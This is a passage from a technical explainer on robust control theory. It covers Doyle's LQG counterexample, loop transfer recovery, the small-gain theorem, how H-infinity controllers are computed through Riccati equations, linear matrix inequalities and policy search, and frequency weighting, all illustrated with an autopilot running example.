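The stability margins are also small for moderate values of q and σ. Both d and f are greater than 4 for any positive q and σ, so df is greater than 16 and the upper limit on m is below 1.0625. With q = σ = 1, the loop is stable only for m between about 0.92 and 1.06. The two conditions above would allow m to fall to 0.875, but they are necessary, not sufficient, and the loop becomes unstable before that. The phase margin is 9 degrees for added lag and only 3.4 degrees for added lead.

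The plant is not especially hard to control. An LQR with q = 1 that measures both states tolerates any m above 0.47 and has a phase margin of 62 degrees. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, the standard type in industry, can tolerate any m above 0.33 with only the single noisy measurement, and has a phase margin of 46 degrees.

### Changing the noise model to recover the margins

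An unusual feature of the example is that one noise signal enters both states equally. It is more common to assume that the noise enters at the plant input, which here means only in the equation for x₂. Recalculating the margins with this noise model, and with q = 1 throughout, gives these results:

| Design | Stable range of m | Phase margin (lag) |
|---|---|---|
| LQR, both states measured | 0.47 upwards | 62° |
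| LQG, noise in both states, σ = 1 | 0.92 to 1.06 | 9° |
| LQG, noise in both states, σ = 10¹² | 0.90 to 1.0000002 | 18° |
| LQG, noise at the plant input, σ = 1 | 0.91 to 1.08 | 9° |
| LQG, noise at the plant input, σ = 10⁶ | 0.52 to 6.05 | 51° |
| LQG, noise at the plant input, σ = 10¹² | 0.47 to 167 | 61° |

Moving the noise to the plant input makes little difference when σ = 1, so the unusual noise model does not fully explain the poor margins. However, where the noise enters does determine whether a larger σ helps. When it enters at the plant input, increasing σ eventually restores the LQR margins almost completely, although the upper limit on m grows only as the fourth root of σ.

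A gain error acts like an extra disturbance (m − 1)u at the plant input. A filter designed for large disturbances at that input relies less on the model's prediction of the effect of u and more on the measurement. In Doyle's version, the filter is designed for disturbances that always affect both states at once, which a gain error does not do.

This technique is called loop transfer recovery. *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025) traces it to work by Huibert Kwakernaak on performance and a later paper by Doyle and Gunter Stein on robustness. The designer first chooses an LQR with a satisfactory loop gain, then adds fictitious noise at the plant input and increases it until the LQG loop gain approaches that of the LQR. *A generalization of the Linear Quadratic Gaussian Loop Transfer Recovery procedure (LQG/LTR)* describes the method as a "heuristic remedy".

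Lehtomaki and colleagues note that the method achieves full recovery only for a minimum-phase plant, which has no zeros in the right half of the complex plane. Such zeros often make a plant respond in the wrong direction at first, as when some aircraft briefly sink before climbing. Recovery gives the margins at the plant's input or at its output, but not necessarily at both.

Loop transfer recovery also weakens the original case for LQG. A designer who sets σ to 10¹² to get better margins is no longer describing the real noise, so the resulting controller no longer minimizes the expected cost under the real disturbances. Lee and colleagues make the same point, that fictitious noise improves robustness but worsens performance on the stated LQG objective.

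### How general the failure is

Doyle's example proves that LQG has no guaranteed margins, but it doesn't show that LQG designs usually have poor ones. Lehtomaki and colleagues mention that an LQG loop sometimes has better margins than the corresponding LQR. Lee and colleagues call their discrete-time version of the example "contrived" and say it has no immediate physical application.

Stable plants can have the same weakness as Doyle's unstable one. Lee and colleagues also constructed a stable plant whose LQG controller becomes extremely sensitive to the input gain as sensor noise and the penalty on control effort both approach zero. They expect similar trouble in plants that respond much more strongly to some combinations of inputs than to others. They also studied controllers designed from a plant model estimated from data. In their unstable example, the extra LQG cost caused by estimation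 errors grows as σ^(−3/2), where σ is now both the sensor noise and the penalty on control effort. The best achievable cost stays roughly constant, so better sensors can make the design harder to learn.

Practical projects ran into similar problems before Doyle's paper appeared. Safonov and Fan recall a classified study in which an LQG controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. An LQG study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft also had disappointing results. In retrospect, Safonov and Fan attribute both failures to neglect of stability margins, but they give no margins for either design. Lehtomaki and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They plotted the loop gain of a published LQG design and found a phase margin of less than 10 degrees. They warn that such designs can look quite reasonable in time-response simulations.

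MacMillan and McCuller (2026), in *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, designed a family of LQG controllers for one of the loops that keep the mirrors aligned at LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. They fitted the noise models to measurements. Every LQG controller had a phase margin below 10 degrees, while the usual minimum is 30 degrees. The closed-loop gain peaked at up to about 70 times its value at zero frequency. One likely reason is that moving the mirrors takes almost no energy, so the cost function had no ordinary penalty on control effort to restrain the controller. MacMillan and McCuller obtained acceptable margins by adding an H-infinity bound to the LQG problem.

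Predictive control can have the same weakness. When none of its limits is active, a linear predictive controller with a quadratic cost and a Kalman filter behaves much like an LQG controller. Many stability proofs for predictive control assume that the controller knows the whole state exactly, so they apply to the LQR case and establish little about the margins of a controller that has to estimate the state. The widespread use of predictive control suggests that sensible weights usually avoid disaster, but an engineer can't know this about a particular design without checking its margins. Doyle concluded in 1978 that LQG designers have to do this for each design, just as classical designers do.

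There is some disagreement about how much the LQR guarantee was worth. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares an LQR-based controller with an alternative whose margins are equally large at the flight condition studied, and lists as an advantage of LQR that its margins hold at every flight condition a production design must cover. Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, writes that the LQR guarantees had no practical value and that the whole idea of guaranteed margins is "a bit silly". The delay calculation above supports some of this scepticism. For Doyle's plant, raising q from 1 to 1,000 increases the LQR phase margin from 62 to 87 degrees but reduces the tolerated delay from 0.27 to 0.045 seconds. A guaranteed phase margin therefore does not ensure tolerance to delay, the kind of error that matters most in a fast loop.

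### The small-gain theorem

Gain and phase margins can also miss errors in plants with several inputs. Lehtomaki and colleagues give an example that a few lines of algebra can check:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + u₁ + 50u₂

ẋ₂ = −x₂ + u₂

with the control law u₁ = −x₁ and u₂ = −x₂. The gains of both inputs can take any positive values, even at the same time, without destabilizing the loop. But suppose that a fraction ε of u₁ leaks into the second input, so that the plant receives u₂ + εu₁ in place of u₂. The closed loop is then unstable whenever ε is below −0.08. Engineers who vary only the gains would conclude that the design is extremely robust, yet a leak of slightly more than 8 per cent with the wrong sign is enough to ruin it.

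A more general test must allow for any model error up to a certain size. Let z contain the signals that the error depends on, and let w enter the plant where the error acts. The true plant then behaves like the model with an added disturbance Δz, where Δ is an unknown stable system. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lectures on Dynamic Systems* uses the additive form, in which the true plant is the model plus an unknown term. As before, T is the closed-loop map from w to z when the model is exact.

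The small-gain theorem states that if T and Δ are both stable and

‖T‖∞ ‖Δ‖∞ < 1,

then the loop that connects them is stable. The proof follows the energy of the signals around the loop. Since z = T(w + Δz), the definition of the H-infinity norm gives

‖z‖₂ ≤ ‖T‖∞ (‖w‖₂ + ‖Δ‖∞ ‖z‖₂).

Collecting the terms in ‖z‖₂ gives

‖z‖₂ ≤ ‖T‖∞ ‖w‖₂ / (1 − ‖T‖∞ ‖Δ‖∞).

The denominator is positive, so a disturbance of finite energy produces an error signal of finite energy. However, this rearrangement assumes that ‖z‖₂ is finite, which is part of what the theorem must prove. We can avoid this assumption by applying the same steps to the energy up to some finite time, which is always finite. The resulting bound does not depend on the chosen time, so it also holds over all time.

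An H-infinity design therefore also guarantees stability under bounded model error, with no extra design work. If ‖T‖∞ < γ, the loop remains stable for every stable Δ with ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ 1/γ. The error can be a wrong gain, an unmodelled vibration, coupling between channels, or all of these at once. The designer needs to know only a bound on its size. *Robustness analysis for unstructured uncertainty* points out that a computer can reliably check this condition by calculating a single number, and that designers can choose the controller to minimize that number.

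In the running example with z = (x, u), the gain from w to z is √(1 + k²)/√(ω² + k²), which is largest at zero frequency. For k = 2 the peak is 1.118, so by the theorem the loop tolerates every stable model error with a gain below 1/1.118, or 0.894. The loop can fail when the error's gain is exactly 0.894. Suppose that the aircraft achieves only a fifth of the commanded climb rate and also drifts away from its assigned altitude at a rate of 0.4x. The error is then Δz = 0.4x − 0.8u, with a gain of √(0.4² + 0.8²) = 0.894. The true plant is ẋ = 0.2u + 0.4x, and substituting u = −2x gives ẋ = 0, so the aircraft never returns to its assigned altitude.

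The small-gain condition is necessary as well as sufficient, in the sense that a harmful error of this kind always exists at the limit. Suppose that T has one input and one output, and its gain peaks at g at frequency ω₀. One can choose a stable Δ that has gain 1/g at every frequency and exactly the phase needed to make T(jω₀)Δ(jω₀) = 1. A sinusoid of frequency ω₀ then returns unchanged after each trip around the loop, so the oscillation never dies away. NASA's *Robust Control Design and Analysis* (2025), a set of workshop lectures, proves the theorem from the Nyquist criterion, constructs such an error explicitly, and recommends trying it in nonlinear simulations.

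The condition is necessary only if the model error could be any stable system of the given size. A particular error can violate it and still leave the loop stable. In the running example with k = 2, a delay of τ seconds causes the error Δ = e^(−τs) − 1, which acts on u alone. The gain of this error reaches 2 at high frequencies, and the peak gain from w to u is 1, so multiplying the two peaks gives no guarantee. Multiplying the gains at each frequency shows that the loop is stable for delays of up to about 0.74 seconds. The true limit is 0.79 seconds, which the test misses because it uses the size of the error and ignores its phase.

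Designers can make this frequency-by-frequency comparison by including weights in the problem. The test is also too strict when the error has a known structure, such as separate errors in several components, so designers then use a refined version.

No similar theorem holds for the H2 norm, which LQG minimizes. For example, reducing ε in the narrow-band system εs/(s² + εs + 1) makes the H2 norm arbitrarily small but leaves the peak gain at 1. Connecting this system in a loop with a model error Δ = 1 therefore produces an oscillation that never decays, however small the H2 norm is.

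### One norm for noise and model error

According to Doyle's 1996 account, robust stability was the main motive for developing H-infinity methods, and the worst-case treatment of disturbances was secondary. From the argument about unknown disturbances alone, one might instead infer that engineers adopted the H-infinity norm because they distrusted noise statistics.

Doyle concedes that stochastic models suit most real disturbances, which spread their power over a broad range of frequencies. In H-infinity control, designers instead assume that an adversary concentrates the noise at the loop's most sensitive frequency. Doyle writes that this assumption "would seem misguided" if it did not allow designers to treat noise and model error together. Researchers accepted a less realistic measure of performance to get "one norm that let us do everything".

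The benefit comes from the small-gain theorem holding in both directions. The bound ‖T‖∞ < γ limits the effect of disturbances on the error signal, and it holds exactly when the loop stays stable for every stable Δ of gain at most 1/γ. A designer can therefore rewrite a performance requirement as a stability requirement against a fictitious model error. Safonov and Fan credit this observation to Doyle, Wall and Stein in 1982. The designer can then combine real and fictitious errors in one problem and check whether the loop both remains stable and performs well for every plant in the set.

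Doyle was an author of both the LQG counterexample and the standard H-infinity formulas, so the 1996 account is first-hand but also reflects a participant's perspective. Zames had already cited both disturbances and model error in 1981. The mathematics nevertheless supports Doyle's ranking of the two, because a designer who doubts the noise statistics can use other methods, such as minimax LQG, whereas the small-gain argument for handling model error needs a norm that limits the gain at every frequency.

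Doyle saw the compromise on noise as temporary. By 1996 several groups were working on robust H2 performance, which still assumes the worst case for the plant but again treats the disturbance as white noise. Fernando Paganini had described white noise as a set of signals that pass statistical tests for whiteness, so that plant uncertainty and noise fit into one worst-case problem. This let engineers analyse a given controller, but some questions about designing one remained open.

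## How an H-infinity controller is computed

The bound ‖T‖∞ < γ protects a loop against both disturbances and model errors, but finding a controller that meets it is harder than minimizing the H2 norm. The peak of a frequency response is difficult to optimize directly over the controller's coefficients, and the frequency where it occurs can jump as they change. The standard method therefore works with signals over time and treats the design as a game between the controller and the disturbance. The game can be solved using only Riccati equations similar to those of LQG.

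### A game between controller and disturbance

Squaring the definition of the H-infinity norm suggests the payoff

J = ‖z‖₂² − γ²‖w‖₂².

The design problem can be treated as a zero-sum game in which an opponent chooses w to maximize J and the controller chooses u to minimize it. Error energy raises J, while each unit of disturbance energy lowers it by γ², so a lower γ reduces the opponent's penalty for using larger disturbances.

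Suppose the plant starts at rest and the controller is linear. Doubling a disturbance then quadruples J, so if any disturbance makes J positive, the opponent can make J arbitrarily large by scaling that disturbance up. If none does, the opponent can do no better than apply no disturbance, which gives J = 0. Apart from the borderline case ‖T‖∞ = γ, the condition ‖T‖∞ < γ holds exactly when no disturbance makes J positive.

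According to *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs* (Başar and Bernhard, 2008), the minimax work of the 1960s already drew on game theory and took the term "minimax controller" from the statistical decision theory of the 1950s. A feedback controller reacts throughout the game, so the theory must specify what each player knows at each moment. The theory of such dynamic games was then at an early stage, and the early attempts produced no general method for computing controllers.

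### Completing the square

Suppose that the controller measures the whole state, and that z penalizes the state and the input separately, so that |z|² = |C₁x|² + |u|². The solution given by Doyle and colleagues starts from a symmetric matrix X that satisfies the Riccati equation

AᵀX + XA + C₁ᵀC₁ + X(γ⁻²B₁B₁ᵀ − B₂B₂ᵀ)X = 0.

The quantity xᵀXx changes over time at the rate

xᵀ(AᵀX + XA)x + 2wᵀB₁ᵀXx + 2uᵀB₂ᵀXx.

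Use the Riccati equation to replace AᵀX + XA, then add |z|² − γ²|w|² to both sides. The terms on the right now form two complete squares:

|z|² − γ²|w|² + d/dt(xᵀXx) = |u + B₂ᵀXx|² − γ²|w − γ⁻²B₁ᵀXx|².

Integrating over all time, with the state returning to zero at the end, gives

J = x(0)ᵀXx(0) + ‖u + B₂ᵀXx‖₂² − γ²‖w − γ⁻²B₁ᵀXx‖₂².

Both players' best strategies can be read off this line. The controller can only add to J through the first square, so it should make that square zero with

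u = −B₂ᵀXx.

The opponent can only lose through the second square, so the worst disturbance is

w = γ⁻²B₁ᵀXx.

Neither player can improve by deviating alone, so the two strategies form a saddle point. When both players use them, J equals x(0)ᵀXx(0), the value of the game. If the plant starts at rest and the controller follows its law, J is the negative of a square for every disturbance. Hence J ≤ 0, which means ‖z‖₂ ≤ γ‖w‖₂. A short additional argument makes the inequality strict.

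The controller needs no memory and does not have to measure the disturbance w. Doyle and colleagues found that a controller that measures both w and x cannot achieve a smaller bound than one that measures only x.

LQR has the same Riccati equation without the term γ⁻²XB₁B₁ᵀX. This term has the opposite sign to the control term, so the matrix in brackets is indefinite (it can be positive in some directions and negative in others). An LQR solution exists under mild conditions on the plant, but an H-infinity solution may not exist when γ is small, because it may be impossible for any controller to limit the effect of the disturbance that much. Engineers can therefore test whether γ is achievable by checking whether a suitable X exists.

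A suitable X must be a stabilizing solution, which means that the state returns to zero when both players follow their strategies. There is at most one such solution. X must also be positive semidefinite, meaning that xᵀXx is never negative, since otherwise the control law may fail to stabilize the plant when there is no disturbance. For example, for the plant ẋ = x + u + w with z = (x, u) and γ = 0.9, the stabilizing solution is X = −7.99, which gives the control law u = 7.99x. The formula for the gain from w to z has a peak of 0.896, so the bound appears to be met, but the closed loop ẋ = 8.99x + w is unstable.

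### Gains for the running example

In the running example A = 0, B₁ = B₂ = 1 and |C₁x|² = x², so the Riccati equation becomes

1 − (1 − γ⁻²)X² = 0.

Its positive solution is also the feedback gain:

k = X = γ/√(γ² − 1).

A real solution exists only for γ above 1. No controller could achieve a γ below 1, because the autopilot has to cancel a steady updraft with an equal commanded descent, which makes ‖u‖₂ as large as ‖w‖₂ in the limit of a very long updraft.

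For γ = 1.1, the gain is about 2.40 and the worst disturbance is about 1.98x. LQG gives k = 1 for the same plant and error signal, because without the extra term the equation is 1 − X² = 0.

The worst disturbance is an updraft when the aircraft is too high and a downdraft when it is too low. The loop under this disturbance is ẋ = −2.40x + 1.98x, so the height error shrinks at a rate of 0.42 per second instead of 2.40. If the aircraft starts 1 metre too high, the total error energy is 1.41 in still air and 8.12 under the worst disturbance. That disturbance has energy 4.72, which carries a penalty of 1.21 × 4.72 = 5.72 in the game. Subtracting the penalty from 8.12 gives 2.40, the value of the game.

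Any gain k above 1/√(γ² − 1), which is 2.18 when γ = 1.1, satisfies the bound, so the formula gives only one of many gains that work. The game-theoretic gain is higher than this threshold because it must also be the best reply to the worst disturbance from every starting height.

The H-infinity gain also depends on where disturbances enter the plant, which the matrix B₁ describes. Suppose the autopilot also controls the aircraft's sideways position, with the same dynamics and penalties as for height, and the air moves only up and down. With γ = 1.1, the H-infinity gain is 2.40 for height and 1 for sideways position. The LQR gain is 1 for both, because white noise can't be predicted from the state and so B₁ doesn't affect the gain. In the game, the opponent chooses the disturbance in response to the state, so the H-infinity controller corrects more strongly in the directions where the disturbance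 can act.

### The 1989 theorem for noisy measurements

When the controller has only the measurement y = C₂x + D₂₁w, the solution needs a second Riccati equation. Doyle and colleagues assumed that the sensor noise has unit weight and is separate from the disturbance acting on the state. The second equation is then a mirror image of the one for X:

AY + YAᵀ + B₁B₁ᵀ + Y(γ⁻²C₁ᵀC₁ − C₂ᵀC₂)Y = 0.

Their theorem states that a stabilizing controller with ‖T‖∞ < γ exists if and only if

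- the equation for X has a stabilizing, positive semidefinite solution
- the equation for Y has one too
- ρ(XY) < γ², where ρ is the spectral radius, the largest magnitude of any eigenvalue.

The last requirement is the coupling condition. When all three hold, one controller that works is the central controller:

dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + B₁ŵ + B₂u + ZYC₂ᵀ(y − C₂x̂)

u = −B₂ᵀXx̂, ŵ = γ⁻²B₁ᵀXx̂, Z = (I − γ⁻²YX)⁻¹.

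Like the LQG controller, the H-infinity controller feeds an estimate of the state into the control law for a fully measured state, and it has as many states as the plant. Unlike a Kalman filter, its filter includes the term B₁ŵ and the factor Z.

The completed square explains the extra term. Let r = w − γ⁻²B₁ᵀXx be the disturbance's departure from its worst strategy. Starting from rest,

‖z‖₂² − γ²‖w‖₂² = ‖u + B₂ᵀXx‖₂² − γ²‖r‖₂².

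The original bound therefore holds when the input stays close enough to the ideal one, −B₂ᵀXx, relative to the size of r. This is an estimation problem, but in terms of r the plant has changed to

ẋ = (A + γ⁻²B₁B₁ᵀX)x + B₁r + B₂u.

The filter in an H-infinity controller has to simulate the plant with the worst-case disturbance included in the dynamics. A Kalman filter simulates the original plant because the average disturbance in LQG is zero.

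In LQG, the best estimate of any combination of states is that same combination of the best state estimates. This does not hold in H-infinity estimation, where the filter depends on the quantity being estimated. In H-infinity control that quantity is the ideal input, so the two halves of the design are less independent than in LQG, although Doyle and colleagues still describe the result as a separation principle.

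### Why the estimates have to be pessimistic

Doyle and colleagues explain the coupling condition with an idea from Peter Whittle's work on risk-sensitive control. The optimal risk-sensitive controller is the same as the central H-infinity controller. For each present state consistent with its measurements, the controller calculates how much the opponent could have gained up to that point and how much it could still gain afterwards.

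The running example shows the calculation once the altimeter has an error n, so that y = x + n and w contains both the air's movement and n. The equations for X and Y are then identical, so both solutions are γ/√(γ² − 1). The opponent's best past payoff is highest at some height error x̄ and falls by γ²(x − x̄)²/Y away from it, because a less plausible position takes more disturbance energy to explain. The future payoff is Xx². Their sum has a maximum only if γ²/Y is greater than X, which is the coupling condition. The maximum is at

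x̂ = x̄/(1 − XY/γ²) = Zx̄.

The controller acts as if the aircraft were at x̂. With γ = 1.5, Z is 5, so when x̄ is 1 metre, the autopilot responds as if the height error were 5 metres.

If XY reaches γ², the opponent can gain without limit by making larger and larger errors credible, and no controller meets the bound. In this example XY = γ²/(γ² − 1), so the coupling condition requires γ above √2, or about 1.414. Both Riccati equations have good solutions for every γ above 1. For γ between 1 and 1.414, a controller with perfect measurements can meet the bound, but one with the noisy altimeter cannot. Doyle and colleagues expect that the coupling condition will usually fail first.

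These are the central controllers for several values of γ:

| γ | Control gain, X | ŵ for each metre of x̂ | Filter gain, ZY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.42 | 1.41 | 0.70 | 87 |
| 1.5 | 1.34 | 0.60 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.29 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.02 | 0.04 | 1.06 |
| LQG | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The controller approaches the LQG controller as γ grows because γ enters every formula only through γ⁻². As this factor goes to zero, the Riccati equations become those of LQG, ŵ goes to zero and Z becomes the identity. In the game, the penalty on disturbances becomes so large that the opponent hardly uses them.

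The central controller is one of many that meet the bound. The theorem's companion result describes all of them with a free parameter, which can be any stable system with an H-infinity norm below γ. Setting the parameter to zero gives the central controller, and the convergence to LQG depends on this choice.

### Searching for the smallest γ

The theorem tests a given γ but has no formula for the smallest achievable one. As γ increases, X, Y and ρ(XY) all decrease, so a value that passes the test is followed only by values that pass. This allows a bisection search, usually called γ-iteration. Megretski (2004), in *Algorithms for H-Infinity Optimization*, describes how MATLAB's function `hinfsyn` carries it out:

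1. Start with a lower bound on the achievable γ and an upper bound that passes the test.
2. Set γ halfway between them and try to solve both Riccati equations.
3. If both solutions exist, are positive semidefinite and satisfy the coupling condition, make γ the new upper bound. Otherwise, make it the new lower bound.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the bounds are close enough.
5. Compute the central controller for the upper bound.

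Software solves each Riccati equation using the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix twice the size of the unknown. For X, this Hamiltonian matrix has block rows (A, γ⁻²B₁B₁ᵀ − B₂B₂ᵀ) and (−C₁ᵀC₁, −Aᵀ). If any eigenvalue lies on the imaginary axis, there is no stabilizing solution. Otherwise, half of the eigenvalues have negative real parts. The software places their eigenvectors side by side, splits the array into a top half X₁ and a bottom half X₂, and computes X = X₂X₁⁻¹, provided that X₁ is invertible.

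In the running example, the eigenvalues are ±√(1 − γ⁻²), which are real for γ above 1 and imaginary for γ below 1. For γ = 1.1, the negative eigenvalue is −0.42, so the height error decays at a rate of 0.42 under the worst disturbance. The corresponding eigenvector is (1, 2.40), which gives X = 2.40.

With the noisy altimeter and starting bounds of 1 and 2, the search tests 1.5 (pass), 1.25 (fail), 1.375 (fail), 1.4375 (pass), 1.40625 (fail) and 1.421875 (pass). These six tests leave an interval 0.016 wide that contains the true limit of 1.414. Ten tests would reduce the width to 0.001.

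Designers usually stop a little above the limit on purpose. Megretski points out that the optimal loop has the same largest gain at every frequency, so the error does not die away even for very fast disturbances. In the altimeter example, as γ falls towards √2, the filter gain in the table rises and the central controllers approach the law u = −1.41y. A direct calculation confirms that the largest gain from w to z under this law is exactly √2 at every frequency. The law does no filtering, so sensor noise of any frequency goes straight to the control signal.

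Plants with several inputs or measurements may also have many optimal controllers, some clearly worse than others. Megretski gives an example with two unconnected estimation problems, one with half the error of the other. The norm depends only on the larger error, so a range of estimators for the easier problem count as optimal, including some that are needlessly poor. Reliable numerical methods for the exact optimum are also hard to write.

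### The earlier route through operator theory

Doyle and colleagues first obtained their formulas through a much longer derivation. Zames had posed the problem in terms of transfer functions, and most early solutions used interpolation by analytic functions or operator theory. Doyle recalls that many people thought these methods would end the dominance of state-space models in control. The methods then proved difficult to use for plants with several inputs and outputs.

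The first general solution, in 1984, began by describing every stabilizing controller in terms of a free stable parameter, Q. The closed-loop map is then T₀ + UQV, where T₀, U and V are known. Further transformations reduce the design to the Nehari problem, which is to find the stable system closest to a given unstable one.

This solved the problem in principle, but it needed several Riccati equations of increasing size and produced complicated controllers. For a plant with n states, the last step appears to give a controller with 3n states, and it takes tedious algebra to show that 2n of them cancel. The final formulas were so simple and so similar to those of LQG that Doyle and colleagues looked for a direct proof, which they published in 1989. Khargonekar, Petersen, Rotea and Zhou had meanwhile shown that a constant gain from a single Riccati equation is enough when the controller measures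 the whole state.

Tadmor (1990), in *Worst-Case Design in the Time Domain*, solved the game with a standard tool of optimal control, Pontryagin's maximum principle, which gives a general condition that optimal inputs must satisfy. In Tadmor's version, the second Riccati equation contains the solution of the first, so no separate coupling condition is needed. The method also handles plants that change with time and tasks that end at a fixed time, which frequency-domain analysis does not cover.

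### Linear matrix inequalities

Designers can replace the Riccati equations with linear matrix inequalities. For the running example with perfect measurements, look for a number p > 0 such that

d/dt(px²) + |z|² − γ²w² < 0

for every nonzero combination of x and w. Integrating this inequality from rest gives the required bound on energy. The left side is largest when w = px/γ², which leaves the condition

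−2kp + 1 + k² + p²/γ² < 0.

It contains the product of the unknowns k and p. In larger plants, such products generally make a problem nonconvex and therefore hard to solve reliably. Dividing by p² and introducing the new unknowns q = 1/p and ℓ = k/p gives

(ℓ − 1)² + q² < 1 − γ⁻².

The solutions with q > 0 form half of a disc, which is convex, and each solution gives a usable gain k = ℓ/q. The disc has a positive radius only when γ is above 1. For γ = 1.1, the usable gains found this way are exactly those above 2.18. The Riccati solution lies on the edge of the disc, at q = 0.42 and ℓ = 1.

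For larger plants, q and ℓ become matrices and the condition becomes a linear matrix inequality. A more elaborate change of variables also gives a linear matrix inequality for controllers with noisy measurements. In *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth H∞ Output-Feedback Policy Search*, Soleymani and Jaillet (2026) double γ until the inequality has a solution, then bisect. To recover a stabilizing controller, they solve a strict version of the inequality with γ slightly above its final value. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

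The linear matrix inequalities usually take longer to solve than Riccati equations, but the designer can add further requirements to them, as long as these are also convex in the new unknowns.

### Searching over controllers directly

Neither method lets the designer require a simple controller. The central controller has as many states as the plant and any filters the designer has added to it combined, whereas an engineer may want a PID controller with three adjustable numbers. Fixed-structure methods choose the form of the controller first and then adjust its coefficients to lower ‖T‖∞ directly. Researchers proposed such methods in the 2000s and wrote software for them, such as the HIFOO package, but could not guarantee that the search would find the best controller.

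The H-infinity norm has kinks, which complicate the search for the best controller. In the version of the running example where the autopilot issues one command per second, the model is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with perfect measurements. When the gain k is below 1, a steady wind is the worst disturbance, and raising k reduces the norm. When k is above 1, the worst wind reverses every second, and raising k increases the norm. The best gain is therefore k = 1, where the slope jumps from −0.71 to 2.12 and is never zero. To find such points, a search must use a broader definition of a stationary point that requires only some weighted average of the nearby slopes to be zero.

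The norm is also generally nonconvex, so a search might get stuck at a suboptimal stationary point. Guo and Hu (2022) proved in *Global Convergence of Direct Policy Search for State-Feedback H∞ Robust Control* that this cannot happen when the controller measures the whole state and no structure is imposed on its gain matrix. Their proof uses the hidden convex set from the previous method. A straight line in that set from the current controller to the best one corresponds to a curved path of controllers along which the guaranteed norm falls steadily, so any suboptimal controller can be changed in a direction that lowers the norm. *Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part II* (Zheng, Pai and Tang, 2024) develops this argument into a general framework that covers LQG and H-infinity control.

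Guo and Hu's search method converges to the optimum, but they could not say how fast. The question was still open in the survey *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies* (2022). In 2025, Watanabe, Liao and Zheng gave a rate for reaching a nearly stationary controller, assuming that every controller tried along the way stabilizes the plant.

Wang and Tang (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings*, removed this assumption and bounded the distance from the optimal norm itself. Their method needs only values of the norm. It shifts the gain matrix slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, then estimates the slope from the difference between the two norms. A penalty on moving far from the last accepted controller keeps each stage of the search well behaved, and a rule for the step size keeps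 the trial controllers stabilizing with high probability. For a gain matrix with d entries, the number of evaluations needed to come within ε of the optimum is roughly proportional to d/ε³. Making ε ten times smaller requires about a thousand times as many evaluations, whereas bisection needs three or four more tests.

Noisy measurements also complicate the search, because many sets of coefficients then describe the same controller, whose internal states can be rescaled or mixed without changing how it responds to y. Soleymani and Jaillet pick one set of coefficients to represent each controller. They prove that, within a bounded region where the hidden convex description is exact, a nearly stationary controller is also nearly optimal, with an error proportional to how far it is from stationary. They also derive a convergence rate for an existing search method under an additional continuity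 assumption. They leave open how to analyse methods whose trial controllers only come close to the region where the result applies.

These proofs do not yet cover the situations where direct search would be most useful. If the designer has a model and accepts a full-order controller, Riccati equations and linear matrix inequalities already solve the problem, as Soleymani and Jaillet acknowledge. PID and other structured controllers generally lack the hidden convexity, so for them the search is guaranteed only to reach a stationary point. Without a model, the designer has to estimate each norm from experiments, but Wang and Tang assume exact values.

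Some reinforcement learning researchers have trained a controller and an opponent to play this game by trial and error. Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2005), based their method on H-infinity control and used a payoff that penalizes the opponent for its disturbances. On a linearized pendulum, the learned strategies matched the analytical H-infinity solution. On the full swing-up task, their controller coped with changes in the pendulum's weight and friction that a standard learner could not handle. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues also cited H-infinity control as an inspiration for *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), in which neural networks control simulated walking and swimming robots while an opponent applies forces to the robots. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) examined this approach on linear plants and found that simply alternating between the two players'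 updates can destabilize the system. The running example suggests why the starting point matters: if γ is 1.1 and learning starts from the LQG gain of 1, which is below the required 2.18, the opponent's payoff has no upper limit, so the opponent has no best strategy to learn.

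## How a designer's knowledge enters through weights

The H-infinity designs described so far guard equally against all disturbances of the same energy, including, in the running example, air that reverses direction a hundred times a second. Engineers know that air doesn't behave like this. They put that knowledge into the design with a weighting filter, a transfer function W that is large only at frequencies where the disturbance may be large. They write the disturbance as w = Wv and let v, instead of w, be any signal of limited energy.

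### The same filter in both methods

Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990), in *Feedback Control Theory*, write the resulting set of signals as

(1/2π) ∫ |w(jω)/W(jω)|² dω ≤ 1.

A gust at a frequency where |W| is 0.1 counts a hundred times as much toward the energy limit as an equal gust where |W| is 1. The worst case is now taken only over signals filtered through W.

LQG designers use the same device when they pass white noise through a shaping filter. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, draw a single diagram for both methods, in which the input v is either white noise or an arbitrary signal of bounded energy or power. If v is white noise, the filter's output w has the spectrum |W|². In the worst-case version, v may have all its energy or power at the one frequency that does the most harm.

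The running example shows how much the filter matters. Let W(s) = 0.1/(s + 0.1), which passes very slow air movements unchanged and reduces those at 1 radian per second to a tenth. Suppose that the autopilot measures the air's vertical speed w as well as the height error x. The filter adds a second state equation, ẇ = −0.1w + 0.1v, and solving the two-state Riccati equations gives these control laws:

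| | No filter | Slow air |
|---|---|---|
| LQG | u = −x | u = −x − 0.91w |
| H-infinity, γ = 1.1 | u = −2.40x | u = −1.00x − 0.96w |

The two methods disagree by a factor of 2.4 without the filter but nearly agree with it, because the filter prevents the imagined opponent from changing the wind instantly in response to the aircraft's height. In this case, the designer's knowledge of the air affects the controller more than the choice between average and worst case.

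### Sensitivity and complementary sensitivity

So far T has stood for the closed-loop map from w to z. Control engineers also use the letter for a different function, and this section follows them, writing H for the map from w to z. If L is the loop gain, the sensitivity and the complementary sensitivity are

S = 1/(1 + L) and T = L/(1 + L).

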